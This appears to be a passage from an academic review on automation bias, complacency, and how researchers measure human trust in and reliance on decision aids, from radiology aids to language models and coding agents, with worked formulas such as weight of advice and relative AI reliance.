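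In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simulated flight task to test whether people miss events that an aid fails to report and whether they follow its wrong instructions. Students tracked a target and responded to events shown on gauges that were always correct. Some also had an aid that usually indicated when an event had occurred and what to do. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

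The comparison with unaided students shows that having the aid caused omissions, so it is stronger evidence than Dzindolet and colleagues' misuse scores, which count errors that people might have made anyway. But it doesn't show how closely the students should have watched the gauges, so it can't establish that they were wrong to rely mostly on the aid.

Complacency and automation bias overlap. Drnec and colleagues treat them as related causes of misuse and say that a lack of monitoring contributes to both. A radiologist who accepts that a circled shadow is a tumour without examining it shows both, but each can also occur alone. An operator who stops watching an autopilot may be complacent, but she shows no automation bias if the autopilot makes no recommendation that could replace her own judgement. A radiologist who studies every circled shadow for a full minute has checked enough, but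 may still read an ambiguous one as a tumour because the aid circled it.

In process control experiments by Manzey's research group, some participants made errors of commission by following a false diagnosis after incomplete verification. Others followed it even though they had called up the information that contradicted it. They may have failed to take in the readings, or discounted them. Requiring everyone to open every reading would do little for this second group. Asking them to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's might help more, but it would take up some of the time the aid was meant to save.

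Alberdi and colleagues, who studied computer-assisted cancer detection, warn against assuming that a person who misses what the aid missed must have relied on it too heavily. A reader of mammograms might examine an unmarked area carefully, remain unsure, and reasonably take the missing mark as some evidence that the tissue is healthy. If the aid rarely misses a tumour, giving weight to a missing mark will improve her decisions on average, even though it will occasionally contribute to a missed cancer. Telling her to be more vigilant would not help, because she had already examined the area carefully.

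### Scales of complacency potential

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in 1993 to measure this tendency. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about everyday automation, such as cash machines and medical scanners. The researchers grouped the statements under confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

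Three of these four headings name constructs that other researchers try to distinguish from complacency. Someone who agrees that cash machines are dependable is probably right, but her answer doesn't show whether she checks her balance afterwards. The scale therefore seems to measure a favourable attitude to automation in general, much like dispositional trust in Hoff and Bashir's scheme.

Merritt and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, developed a shorter scale intended to measure something distinct from trust. Some of its ten statements concern using automation to ease a heavy workload, and the rest concern how closely a person thinks automation needs watching. The statements about watching are much closer to the behaviour of insufficient checking.

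A high score still isn't evidence of complacency. Someone who believes busy people should hand tasks over to automation and not watch it too closely may be right about the automation she uses. In the calculation above, this is the best policy when the aid fails once in 1,000 cases. The scales measure a tendency to check little, and whether that amounts to complacency depends on the system. To validate a scale, researchers would need to give people the same task, with a known failure rate and known losses from checking and from missed failures, record what they check, and see whether high scorers fall further below the optimal amount of checking.

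### Trust and checking in four cases

People often check automation less when they trust it more. Muir and Moray's operators, for example, monitored the pumps less the more they trusted them. Overtrust can clearly lead to complacency. A radiologist who believes that the aid finds 99 tumours in 100, when it finds 80, will probably look too briefly at unmarked lungs, and giving her the correct figures could help.

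Suppose her colleague trusts the aid just as much but works in a hospital that requires a full reading of every scan before the circles appear. He checks everything because he has to. An observer who inferred trust from checking would conclude that he was wary of the aid. His high trust might affect his work only if the hospital dropped the rule.

A third radiologist has seen the aid miss obvious tumours and expects it to miss more. At the end of a night shift, with twenty scans waiting, she accepts its output while barely checking it. She is complacent by the definition used here, although she doesn't trust the aid and knows she is taking a risk. She would learn nothing new from further warnings about its error rate, but a shorter shift or another person checking the scans might help. According to Drnec and colleagues, people with too much to do often make this choice consciously.

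Tiredness doesn't always have this effect. Manzey's group also ran its process control task at night, with people who had been awake for more than 20 hours. They were more careful with the decision aid than they had been during the day, and less prone to complacency and automation bias, but they did worse on a secondary task. Perhaps they knew they were tired and compensated by putting more effort into the task that mattered most. People with no secondary task to neglect, such as a radiologist with twenty scans waiting, may not be able to compensate this way.

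In the fourth case, a clerk uses software that copies addresses from forms into a database. She has checked several thousand entries, found about one error in 1,000, and knows that a wrong address is easy to correct. She now checks only the forms with unusual handwriting. Her trust in the software is justified, and it is sensible for her not to check the other forms. If a letter goes astray, her manager would have to show that checking every form was worth the time to justify calling her complacent.

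### Checking language models and coding agents

Language models make it harder to judge how much checking is enough. The radiologist can compare a circle with the scan in a few seconds, but someone who asks a model for a report or a piece of software may need almost as long to verify the result as to produce it. Errors may also be hard to find. Suppose that reviewing a model's code takes 20 minutes, that one change in five contains a serious bug, and that a missed bug takes three hours to deal with. A review that finds every bug saves 36 minutes on average, so it is worth the 20 minutes. A review that finds only half the bugs saves 18 minutes on average, which is less than it takes. On these figures, a programmer could sensibly skip the second kind of review, even though the model's work is often wrong.

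In the 2025 survey of knowledge workers, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but nobody observed them at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, collected both self-reports and screen recordings from 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and not on others. Three quarters of the programmers said they read every line of code the AI produced. The group accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and the recordings showed that they spent about 9 per cent of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output.

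These programmers don't look complacent. They had good reason to be careful, since they knew the code and would have to live with the results, and the tools of early 2025 made many mistakes. The study provides less evidence about people who use AI for work they couldn't do themselves, who have more need to check the results but are less able to.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 73 per cent in this group and 85 per cent in the other.

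The planted errors did harm, but the result doesn't show whether doctors failed to check the advice or checked it and found it convincing. The 1993 detection rates have the same limitation. The comparison also didn't include doctors who received no advice, so part of the difference could reflect the help that correct advice gave to the other group. Recording which details of each case the doctors reread before they answered would have separated poor checking from poor judgement.

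Users of coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, can check each action before approving it or let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined how people supervise its own agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

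The interruptions suggest that many people check differently as they gain experience, watching the work in progress instead of approving each step. A study that recorded only approvals would have suggested that they grow complacent. Watching may well be more efficient, since approving dozens of harmless commands takes effort and can become automatic, but it is riskier if a single command can do serious damage before anyone reacts. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked the agent may have given it up before they became experienced.

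We can't tell from either percentage whether users check enough. Researchers would also need to know how often the agent's actions cause harm, how much of that harm an interruption prevents, and what else the user could do with the attention that checking takes. Software projects keep unusually good records for estimating some of this. A researcher could log whether a programmer opened the changed files before accepting an agent's work, then count how many of the accepted changes later needed repair. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a similar method when they logged the readings that their participants called up.

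## Why following recommendations is weak evidence of trust

Researchers and managers often use records of accepted recommendations to judge how much people trust an aid, because the records are easy to keep. Trust does make people more likely to follow recommendations, but a doctor who doesn't trust the aid could still make the same final decision as it in 87 per cent of cases, and one who trusts it could agree with it far less often.

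In Vereschak and colleagues' survey, 25 papers measured behaviour, and 18 of these counted the recommendations participants followed. Only four of the 25 related participants' behaviour to whether the system was right. Without that information, a low count is hard to interpret, because someone who rejects most recommendations may have received mostly wrong ones.

### Following an aid without trusting it

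People sometimes follow an aid because they have no alternative. A junior doctor on a night shift may act on an aid's reading of a scan because nobody on duty can read it better, even if she expects the aid to be wrong quite often. Other people follow an aid because they are required to. If a hospital requires a further test for every region the aid circles on a scan, adherence will be close to 100 per cent whatever the staff think of the aid, and will mainly measure obedience to the rule.

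Fear of blame can have the same effect. A radiologist who is fairly sure that a circled shadow is harmless may still order a test to protect herself. If she dismisses the circle and is wrong, the records will show that she overruled a warning, but probably nobody will ask why she ordered a test that found nothing.

She could also order the test for the patient's sake without thinking that the circle probably marks a tumour. In the earlier example of false alarms, only about one circled scan in twelve contained a tumour, but testing all twelve patients may be sensible when a missed tumour is so much worse than an unnecessary test.

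A high workload can also lead people to follow recommendations. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators performed four simulated tasks at once. When an aviator's performance dropped below a threshold, a prompt suggested handing the task to automation. The aviators were more likely to accept when they reported a higher workload. Neither their general propensity to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted whether they accepted.

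With so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect of trust. It was also more likely to detect an effect of workload, because the aviators rated their workload several times during each trial but their trust only once afterwards. The study is therefore better evidence that workload matters than that trust doesn't.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that researchers should move beyond questionnaires towards behavioural measures of trust. This makes sense if the aim is to predict when aviators will use automation. But if the aviators accepted prompts mainly because they were busy, counting accepted prompts would measure their workload more than their trust.

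### Trusting an aid without following it

A nurse may trust an aid that recommends a drug she has no authority to prescribe. A doctor may agree with a recommendation to admit a patient but have no free bed. The records would show a rejection in both cases.

Self-confidence can also keep people from following an aid they trust, as Lee and Moray's rule predicts. A judge may think highly of a risk score but give it little weight because she believes she has a duty to form her own view of each defendant.

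People sometimes reject a recommendation because their trust is well calibrated. For example, a radiologist might overrule her aid on a scan of scarred lungs because she knows it performs poorly on such scans.

Researchers could discover many of these reasons by asking people about their work. It is harder to find out how often a person followed the aid only because she had already reached the same answer.

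### Agreement without influence

Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 85 per cent of cases, and a doctor who never looks at it is right in 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 per cent. With only two possible answers, they agree in all of these cases, so the doctor's adherence is 71 per cent even though the aid has had no influence on her.

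If she does look at the aid, she may sometimes give up her own answer for the aid's. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which she yields. Her adherence is then the baseline of 71 per cent plus *p* times the remaining 29 per cent. Rearranging this gives

*p* = (observed adherence − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If her observed adherence is 87 per cent, *p* is (0.87 − 0.71) / 0.29, or about 55 per cent. The same adherence would imply a different rate of yielding for a doctor of different ability.

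| Doctor's accuracy without the aid | Baseline agreement | Share of disagreements in which she yields, if adherence is 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 70% |
| 80% | 71% | 55% |
| 95% | 82% | 30% |

If a hospital compared only how often a novice and an expert followed the aid's recommendations, it would conclude that they depend on the aid equally, even though the novice gives up her own answer more than twice as often.

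The correction assumes that the doctor's and the aid's errors are independent, and the result can change a lot if they are not. A blurred scan, for example, is likely to mislead both. If they are still 80 and 85 per cent accurate but are both wrong in 10 cases out of 100 instead of 3, they would agree in 85 cases even if the aid had no influence on her. Adherence of 87 per cent would then mean that she yielded in only 2 of the 15 disagreements, or 13 per cent. The baseline is usually lower when the task has more than two possible answers, because the doctor and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree.

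A baseline from the doctor's unaided work will also be misleading if having an aid changes her own accuracy, for example because she examines scans less carefully. The formula also assumes that she never changes her answer when it matches the aid's. If *p* comes out negative, this assumption or the estimated baseline must be wrong. Researchers can avoid estimating a baseline by recording her answer before she sees the aid's, though this changes how she works.

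Even a correct value of *p* measures how much the aid influences people's decisions, not how much they trust it. A doctor who is tired or fears blame may follow the aid in 55 per cent of disagreements without expecting it to be right.

### Two doctors with the same adherence

Suppose two doctors, A and B, each handle 100 cases. Each would be right in 80 per cent of them without help, and both use the same aid, which is right in 85 per cent. Their errors are independent of the aid's.

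| | Cases | Doctor A yields in | Doctor B yields in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the doctor and the aid are right at first | 68 | – | – |
| Only the aid is right | 17 | 14 | 6 |
| Only the doctor is right | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 3 | – | – |
| **Final decisions that match the aid's** | | **87** | **87** |
| **Final decisions that are right** | | **92** | **76** |

Each doctor yields to the aid 16 times, so each has an adherence of 87 per cent. Doctor A yields mostly when the aid is right. She makes 68 + 14 + 10 = 92 correct decisions, more than she or the aid would have made alone. Doctor B yields mostly when her own answer was right, and makes 68 + 6 + 2 = 76 correct decisions. She would have made more by ignoring the aid, and more still by copying all its answers.

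B follows the aid in 87 per cent of cases whether it is right or wrong. On average, she would get the same result by following it in 87 of every 100 cases, chosen at random, and giving the opposite answer in the other 13. A follows it in 96 per cent of the cases where it is right and in 33 per cent of those where it is wrong. Total adherence does not show this difference between them.

The table shows that A makes much better use of the aid, but it still doesn't show which doctor trusts the aid more. Both might rate their trust as 6 out of 7, and A might be better at noticing when she is unsure of her own answer. Or B might trust the aid less but dislike going against it when its answer differs from hers.

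### Identifying hostile ships

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, reported adherence both overall and when the aid was wrong. Their 126 participants steered a ship on a screen that showed six others, one of which was hunting or shadowing theirs. Participants could make up to 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour. From the sixth move on, an aid highlighted the ship that seemed most likely to be hostile. It was right 87 per cent of the time, whereas unaided people in earlier studies answered correctly in about half of trials.

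Participants agreed with the aid in 87 per cent of trials overall, and in 71 per cent of trials where it was wrong. Patton and colleagues note that the overall figure doesn't show whether people agreed blindly or ignored the aid and judged accurately for themselves. They take the lower figure as evidence that participants sometimes used their own judgement to overrule the aid.

They are probably right, but 71 per cent is still high. If a person ignored the aid and picked the wrong ship half the time, and their errors were independent of the aid's, they would choose the same wrong ship as the aid in only about one trial in ten. The aid therefore seems to have influenced most of these decisions. Some of the agreement may have arisen because a harmless ship happened to move along with the participant's, which could lead both the participant and the aid to identify it as hostile. The figure also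 comes from only about two of each participant's 16 trials with the aid.

Participants agreed with the aid in 87 per cent of trials, which equals the aid's accuracy, but they gave the correct answer in only 75 per cent. Their agreement was therefore not perfectly calibrated. Agreeing in 87 per cent of trials is ideal only if those are the trials in which the aid is right. People who can't tell when an aid is wrong, and who are less accurate than it is, should follow it every time.

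Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining why the aid had highlighted a ship. They rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for the others, but did not agree with the aid significantly more often (88 and 86 per cent). The explanation may have increased trust without changing behaviour, or the half-point difference in trust may have been too small to have a detectable effect.

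### Explanations and the share of advice followed

Studies may disagree about whether explanations increase trust in AI partly because they measure trust differently. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two such studies. Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. That percentage increased when the system highlighted the relevant words or showed similar examples. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure trust in an algorithm for university admissions. Their explanations improved understanding but did not affect trust.

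Scharowski and colleagues argue that researchers may be wrong to infer people's trust in a system from behaviour alone, or their reliance on it from attitudes alone. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet's group in which people rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

This argument rightly separates attitude from behaviour, but data like Lai and Tan's also require separating agreement from reliance, because a person can give the same answer as the machine without relying on it. Lai and Tan's explanations also improved people's performance. Suppose that highlighting suspicious words raises a reader's own accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, and that she never changes her answer to match the machine's. If the machine is right 85 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, her agreement with it rises from 57 to 71 per cent. A researcher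 who used this percentage to measure trust would report a large increase, although the highlighting had only made the reader better at the task.

In this example, Lai and Tan's participants may have become both more skilled and more trusting of the machine. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving one group the highlighted words without any prediction and measuring how accurate its members become.

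### Accepting the advice but not the reasons

People may also follow a recommendation but reject the reasoning behind it. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether to accept a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. It advises her to decline so that she is free to take a bigger offer later. She declines, but because she wants to be with her children. Her decision matches the advice, yet she has little reason to expect good advice from this chatbot the next time her career conflicts with her family.

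*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated agreement with a decision from agreement with its reasons. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. One advisor appealed to the participant's values and recommended the option those values favoured. Another recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

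Participants were asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision. In 40 per cent of cases they picked the one that had disagreed with their decision, in 31 per cent the one that had matched both their decision and their reasons, and in 29 per cent the one that had matched only their decision. If agreement with recommendations were a good guide to whose advice people want, the advisor that disagreed should have been picked least often.

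However, the study measured hypothetical choices of an advisor, not whether anyone followed the advice. Some participants may have wanted to hear the case against their preferred option from an advisor that understood their concerns, without intending to change their minds. The researchers also inferred each participant's preferred option from the questionnaire, and may sometimes have been wrong.

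Participants no longer preferred the third advisor when they chose advisors for new tasks. On the same six tasks, they declined to consult any advisor in 12 per cent of choices but refused to let any advisor act on their behalf in 38 per cent. People can be willing to hear an AI's advice without being willing to depend on its decisions, so how often they ask for advice wouldn't be a good measure of trust either.

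### When trust and compliance go together

Trust ratings do sometimes predict how often people follow an aid. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision while an aid advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. Afterwards, they rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted the aid to give accurate advice. Among the 72 students in the first experiment, trust ratings had a correlation of .45 with how often they took the advice (compliance). In the second experiment, with 56 students, the correlation was .59 for those who saw the aid's stated confidence and .67 for those who didn't.

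Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low because even the highest leaves more than half the variation in compliance unexplained. But correlations of .59 and .67 are substantial for a single rating, and random error in the ratings has probably weakened them. They are evidence that following an aid is related to trusting it. However, Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation, across studies, between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it.

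The correlations also don't show that trust made students follow the aid. Students rated their trust at the end, so they may have inferred it partly from what they remembered doing. Skilled students could also have contributed to the correlations by agreeing with the aid independently. Such a student would often choose the same turn as a mostly accurate aid, conclude from the agreement that the aid is good, and rate it highly. Her trust and compliance would both be high even if the aid had never changed her mind. Students who complied more also steered more safely, as we would expect if the aid had helped them or if the better students had agreed with it more often.

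The second experiment also varied how hard it was to see which turn was safer. Compliance fell from 81 per cent on easy problems to 73 on medium and 64 on hard ones, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to depend more on the aid when problems were hard. The aid was always right on the easy problems and wrong on 41 per cent of the hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues infer that students noticed these errors and lost trust.

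The students' trust may well have fallen, but compliance would probably have fallen even if it had not. Suppose that students working without the aid would have been right on 75 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones. If we treat each choice as left or right and assume independent errors within each level of difficulty, students who ignored the aid would have agreed with it on 75 per cent of easy problems and 52 per cent of hard ones. Applying the formula for *p* to the observed figures would then show that students yielded in about 22 per cent of disagreements on easy problems and 26 per cent on hard ones. The aid's influence would have been about the same at both levels, or slightly greater on the hard problems.

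Looking only at problems where the aid was right doesn't solve this, because fewer students would have found the right turn by themselves on the hard problems. An unaided group working on the same problems would show how often students find the right turn without the aid. Asking students to rate their trust separately for easy and hard problems would show whether their trust fell as well.

### Harm and the limits of adherence

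A hospital has good reason to record what doctors do, whatever their attitudes to a decision aid. If a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis because the aid contradicts it, the patient suffers whether the doctor trusted the aid, feared a complaint or was too tired to argue. Attitudes matter mainly when the hospital wants to change that behaviour.

Adherence is also a poor measure of harmful behaviour. Doctors A and B both follow the aid's advice in 87 per cent of cases, yet B makes three times as many wrong decisions as A. A hospital that rewarded high adherence might encourage B to abandon correct judgements even more often, and one that punished it might discourage A from accepting good advice.

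Adherence can still be informative when it is high enough. If an aid is right in 85 cases out of 100 and a doctor's decisions match it in 87, at least two of her decisions must repeat its errors. She might have made those mistakes without the aid. But if a doctor ignored the aid and her errors were independent of its errors, she could not match it in more than 85 per cent of yes-or-no cases over the long run, because even a doctor who was always right would disagree with it whenever it was wrong.

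A change in adherence can also be informative if the cases and the aid's accuracy stay the same. Suppose the doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time goes from matching the aid in 75 per cent of cases to matching it in 87. If her errors are independent of the aid's, the share of disagreements in which she yields has risen from about 14 per cent to 55. Better diagnostic skill couldn't explain all of this increase, so the aid has probably gained influence over her decisions. She may trust it more, or her manager may now ask for a written explanation whenever she overrules it.

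## Better measures of trust and of reliance

Researchers can separate agreement from influence by recording each person's answer before the aid gives its own. More detailed measures also account for how far the person moved towards the advice, whether the aid raised an alarm, and whether the aid was right. But these all measure behaviour, so to learn about trust, researchers still have to ask people about it.

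### Switching after a disagreement

Suppose a radiologist records her reading of each scan, then sees the aid's reading and makes a final decision. The switch fraction is

*switch fraction* = answers changed to match the aid's / first answers that differed from the aid's

The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which a doctor yields to the aid, so researchers can observe *p* directly instead of estimating it from a baseline. Doctors A and B each yielded in 16 of 29 disagreements, a switch fraction of 55 per cent. The measure removes chance agreement but doesn't show that A mostly yielded when the aid was right and B when it was wrong.

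People also change some answers simply because they look at a scan a second time. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking a comparison group to reconsider their answers without seeing any advice.

Recording a first answer also changes the task. A radiologist who has recorded a reading may defend it, or may have looked harder at the scan than she would have with the circles already on it. If a hospital's aid normally shows its circles from the start, the switch fraction measures reliance under a procedure the hospital doesn't use. Even so, participants answered before seeing the advice in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and saw the advice from the start in only four (some experiments did both).

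### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved towards the advice:

*weight of advice* = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a radiologist estimates that a tumour is 20 mm across, the aid says 30 mm and she settles on 24 mm, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice and 1 that she adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 2.5 here.)

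The weight is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice, and erratic if the two are close. If she starts at 29 mm, sees advice of 30 mm and ends at 27 mm, her weight is −2, and a single case like this can distort an average over many scans. An average can also hide different habits. One radiologist with an average of 0.5 may always move halfway to the advice, while another with the same average adopts it completely on half the scans and ignores it on the rest.

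The ideal weight depends on how accurate she and the aid are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to over- or underestimate, the weight that makes her final estimates most accurate is

*best weight* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of her errors and *a* that of the aid's. If hers is 4 mm and the aid's 2 mm, the best weight is 16/20, or 0.8, so a weight of 0.4 means that she makes too little use of the aid. If the figures are the other way round, the best weight is 0.2, and 0.4 is too much.

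### Alarms and silence

For aids that raise alarms, researchers can calculate separately how often people act on an alarm and how often they take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong:

*compliance* = alarms after which the person reports a danger / all alarms

*reliance on silence* = silent cases that the person calls safe / all silent cases

According to Drnec and colleagues' summary of alarm research, false alarms mainly reduce people's compliance with alarms, while missed dangers reduce their reliance on an alarm's silence. This suggests that compliance and reliance should be measured separately. Suppose a supplier makes the lung aid more sensitive, so that it misses fewer tumours but circles more healthy tissue. Radiologists might then dismiss more circles and spend less time on unmarked scans. Their overall adherence to the aid could stay the same even though their responses to circles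 and to unmarked scans had both changed.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) used both measures to compare professional airport screeners with students. Participants looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group could use an aid, which never missed a weapon but sometimes gave a false alarm or marked the wrong object. The screeners followed the aid more often than the students did, both when it gave an alarm and when it did not, although the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

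Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners were better at judging the aid's reliability. They complied with 76 per cent of alarms, and about 75 per cent of alarms were correct. But screeners are also better at finding weapons by themselves. We can use the published averages for participants who worked without the aid to estimate how often each group would have agreed with it by chance. Unaided screeners found about 76 per cent of the weapons and wrongly reported one in about 6 per cent of safe bags. The figures for students were about 48 and 11 per cent.

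| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 3.95 |
| Compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Compliance expected if they ignored the aid | about 59% | about 39% |
| Reliance on silence | 96% | 88% |
| Reliance on silence expected if they ignored the aid | about 94% | about 89% |

These estimates assume that the aid's false alarms were not concentrated on unusually confusing bags. If so, alarms influenced the screeners and students by a similar amount, and the screeners complied more often, mainly because they could see more of the weapons themselves. There is little sign that the aid's silence influenced either group. This would make the two groups' similar trust ratings much less puzzling.

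Researchers can also ask whether trust explains the effect of an aid's errors on compliance. False alarms might lower a person's trust and so lead her to dismiss more alarms. But she might also dismiss them because she is busy and knows that most are false. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of false alarms, measure trust before the next set of decisions, and test whether the change in trust accounts for the change in compliance. Even then, something else that changed along with trust could have caused the change in compliance.

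Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this, because everyone with an aid had the same one. The more students trusted the aid, the more they complied (a correlation of .56), but there was no such relationship among screeners. Trust was unrelated to reliance on the aid's silence in both groups. The correlations come from only 15 students and 12 screeners, and nearly everyone relied on the aid's silence, which left little variation in reliance for trust to explain.

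Compliance can also change because the cases change. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for a target in simulated radar images, each visible for one second. An aid then displayed a 25, 50 or 75 per cent probability that a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target in 8.2 of 24 trials when the aid displayed 25 per cent, 12.5 when it displayed 50 per cent and 18.4 when it displayed 75 per cent. But the aid's figures were accurate, so about 6, 12 and 18 of those trials contained a target. Students with good eyesight who ignored the aid would have produced much the same pattern.

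The trials without a target are better evidence of the aid's influence. Students wrongly reported a target in 26 per cent of these trials when the aid displayed a probability of 25 per cent and in 63 per cent when it displayed 75 per cent, compared with 36 per cent without the aid. Spain and Bliss call compliance a "trust behavior", but they report no trust ratings. The students may simply have believed the displayed probabilities, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants may have.

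### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues defined appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They measure it with two ratios, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. In words, they are

*relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

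*relative self-reliance* = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

The first ratio measures how often people switch to the aid's answer when only the aid is right, and the second measures how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. Unlike adherence and the switch fraction, these ratios clearly distinguish doctor A from doctor B.

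| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 14/17 = 0.82 | 6/17 = 0.35 |
| Relative self-reliance | 10/12 = 0.83 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

Researchers need both ratios, because a doctor who always copies the aid scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. Someone who follows the aid in a randomly chosen share *p* of disagreements will average *p* on the first and 1 − *p* on the second, which add up to 1. Subtracting 1 from the sum of the two ratios therefore shows whether a person tells good advice from bad better than chance. Doctor A gets 0.66, which is better than chance, and Doctor B gets −0.48, which is worse.

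*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why one ratio isn't enough. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed the features behind the advice. But participants who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The first result alone might suggest that examples helped people use the AI well, when they may mostly have made people more willing to defer to it. The size of both effects is very uncertain, as the first could be anything from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent and the second from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent.

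A single score that combines responses to right and wrong advice has a similar weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) than without them (40.0 per cent). If an aid is right in 80 per cent of cases, following it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, raises the score by 3 points (4 gained on right advice and 1 lost on wrong advice) without anyone getting better at spotting errors.

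The two ratios also leave out every case in which the person and the aid agree at first, so they don't measure the harm an aid can do by confirming a person's mistake. For example, a radiologist who misread a scan but had doubts might have looked again if the aid had not agreed with her.

The ratios are also imprecise in short experiments. With 20 cases, a doctor as accurate as A would have only two or three in which she was right and the aid was wrong, so one decision could change her relative self-reliance by a third or a half. Researchers can combine the answers of many participants, but they then learn little about any one participant.

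### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions, excluding studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. They sort the experiments into three views. Ten take what they call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision. Following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. Another ten take what they call the appropriateness view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios.

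The remaining two take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. It concerns whether the technology's influence improved or worsened the decision. The same sequence of answers can have a different name in each view.

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
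| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

In the dominance column, "over-reliance" seems to mean only that the person switched from her own answer to the AI's, since the term also covers cases where switching corrected a mistake. Readers who know the term from research on misuse could easily misread it.

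The views also give different figures for the same person. The aid was wrong in 15 of doctor B's cases, and she ended up agreeing with it in 13 of them, so her over-reliance is 87 per cent under the traditional view. If we count only the 12 cases in which her first answer was right, the figure is 83 per cent. Raees and Papangelis's appendix gives a third formula, which divides the right answers she abandoned by all her disagreements with the aid, giving 10/29, or 34 per cent. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance of 34 and 87 per cent even if their participants behaved in the same way.

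This makes the review's summary of ways to improve reliance hard to interpret. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. Second opinions and cognitive forcing (designing the task so that people have to think about the advice before accepting it) were among the methods that helped. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did explanations based on features or examples. Some of these differences may be due to the measures rather than the methods.

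All three views require a right answer to judge the advice against. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no right answer, and that people can adopt part of it. For example, a lawyer who keeps two paragraphs of a chatbot's letter and rewrites the third has neither accepted nor rejected its advice.

### What a perfect score leaves open

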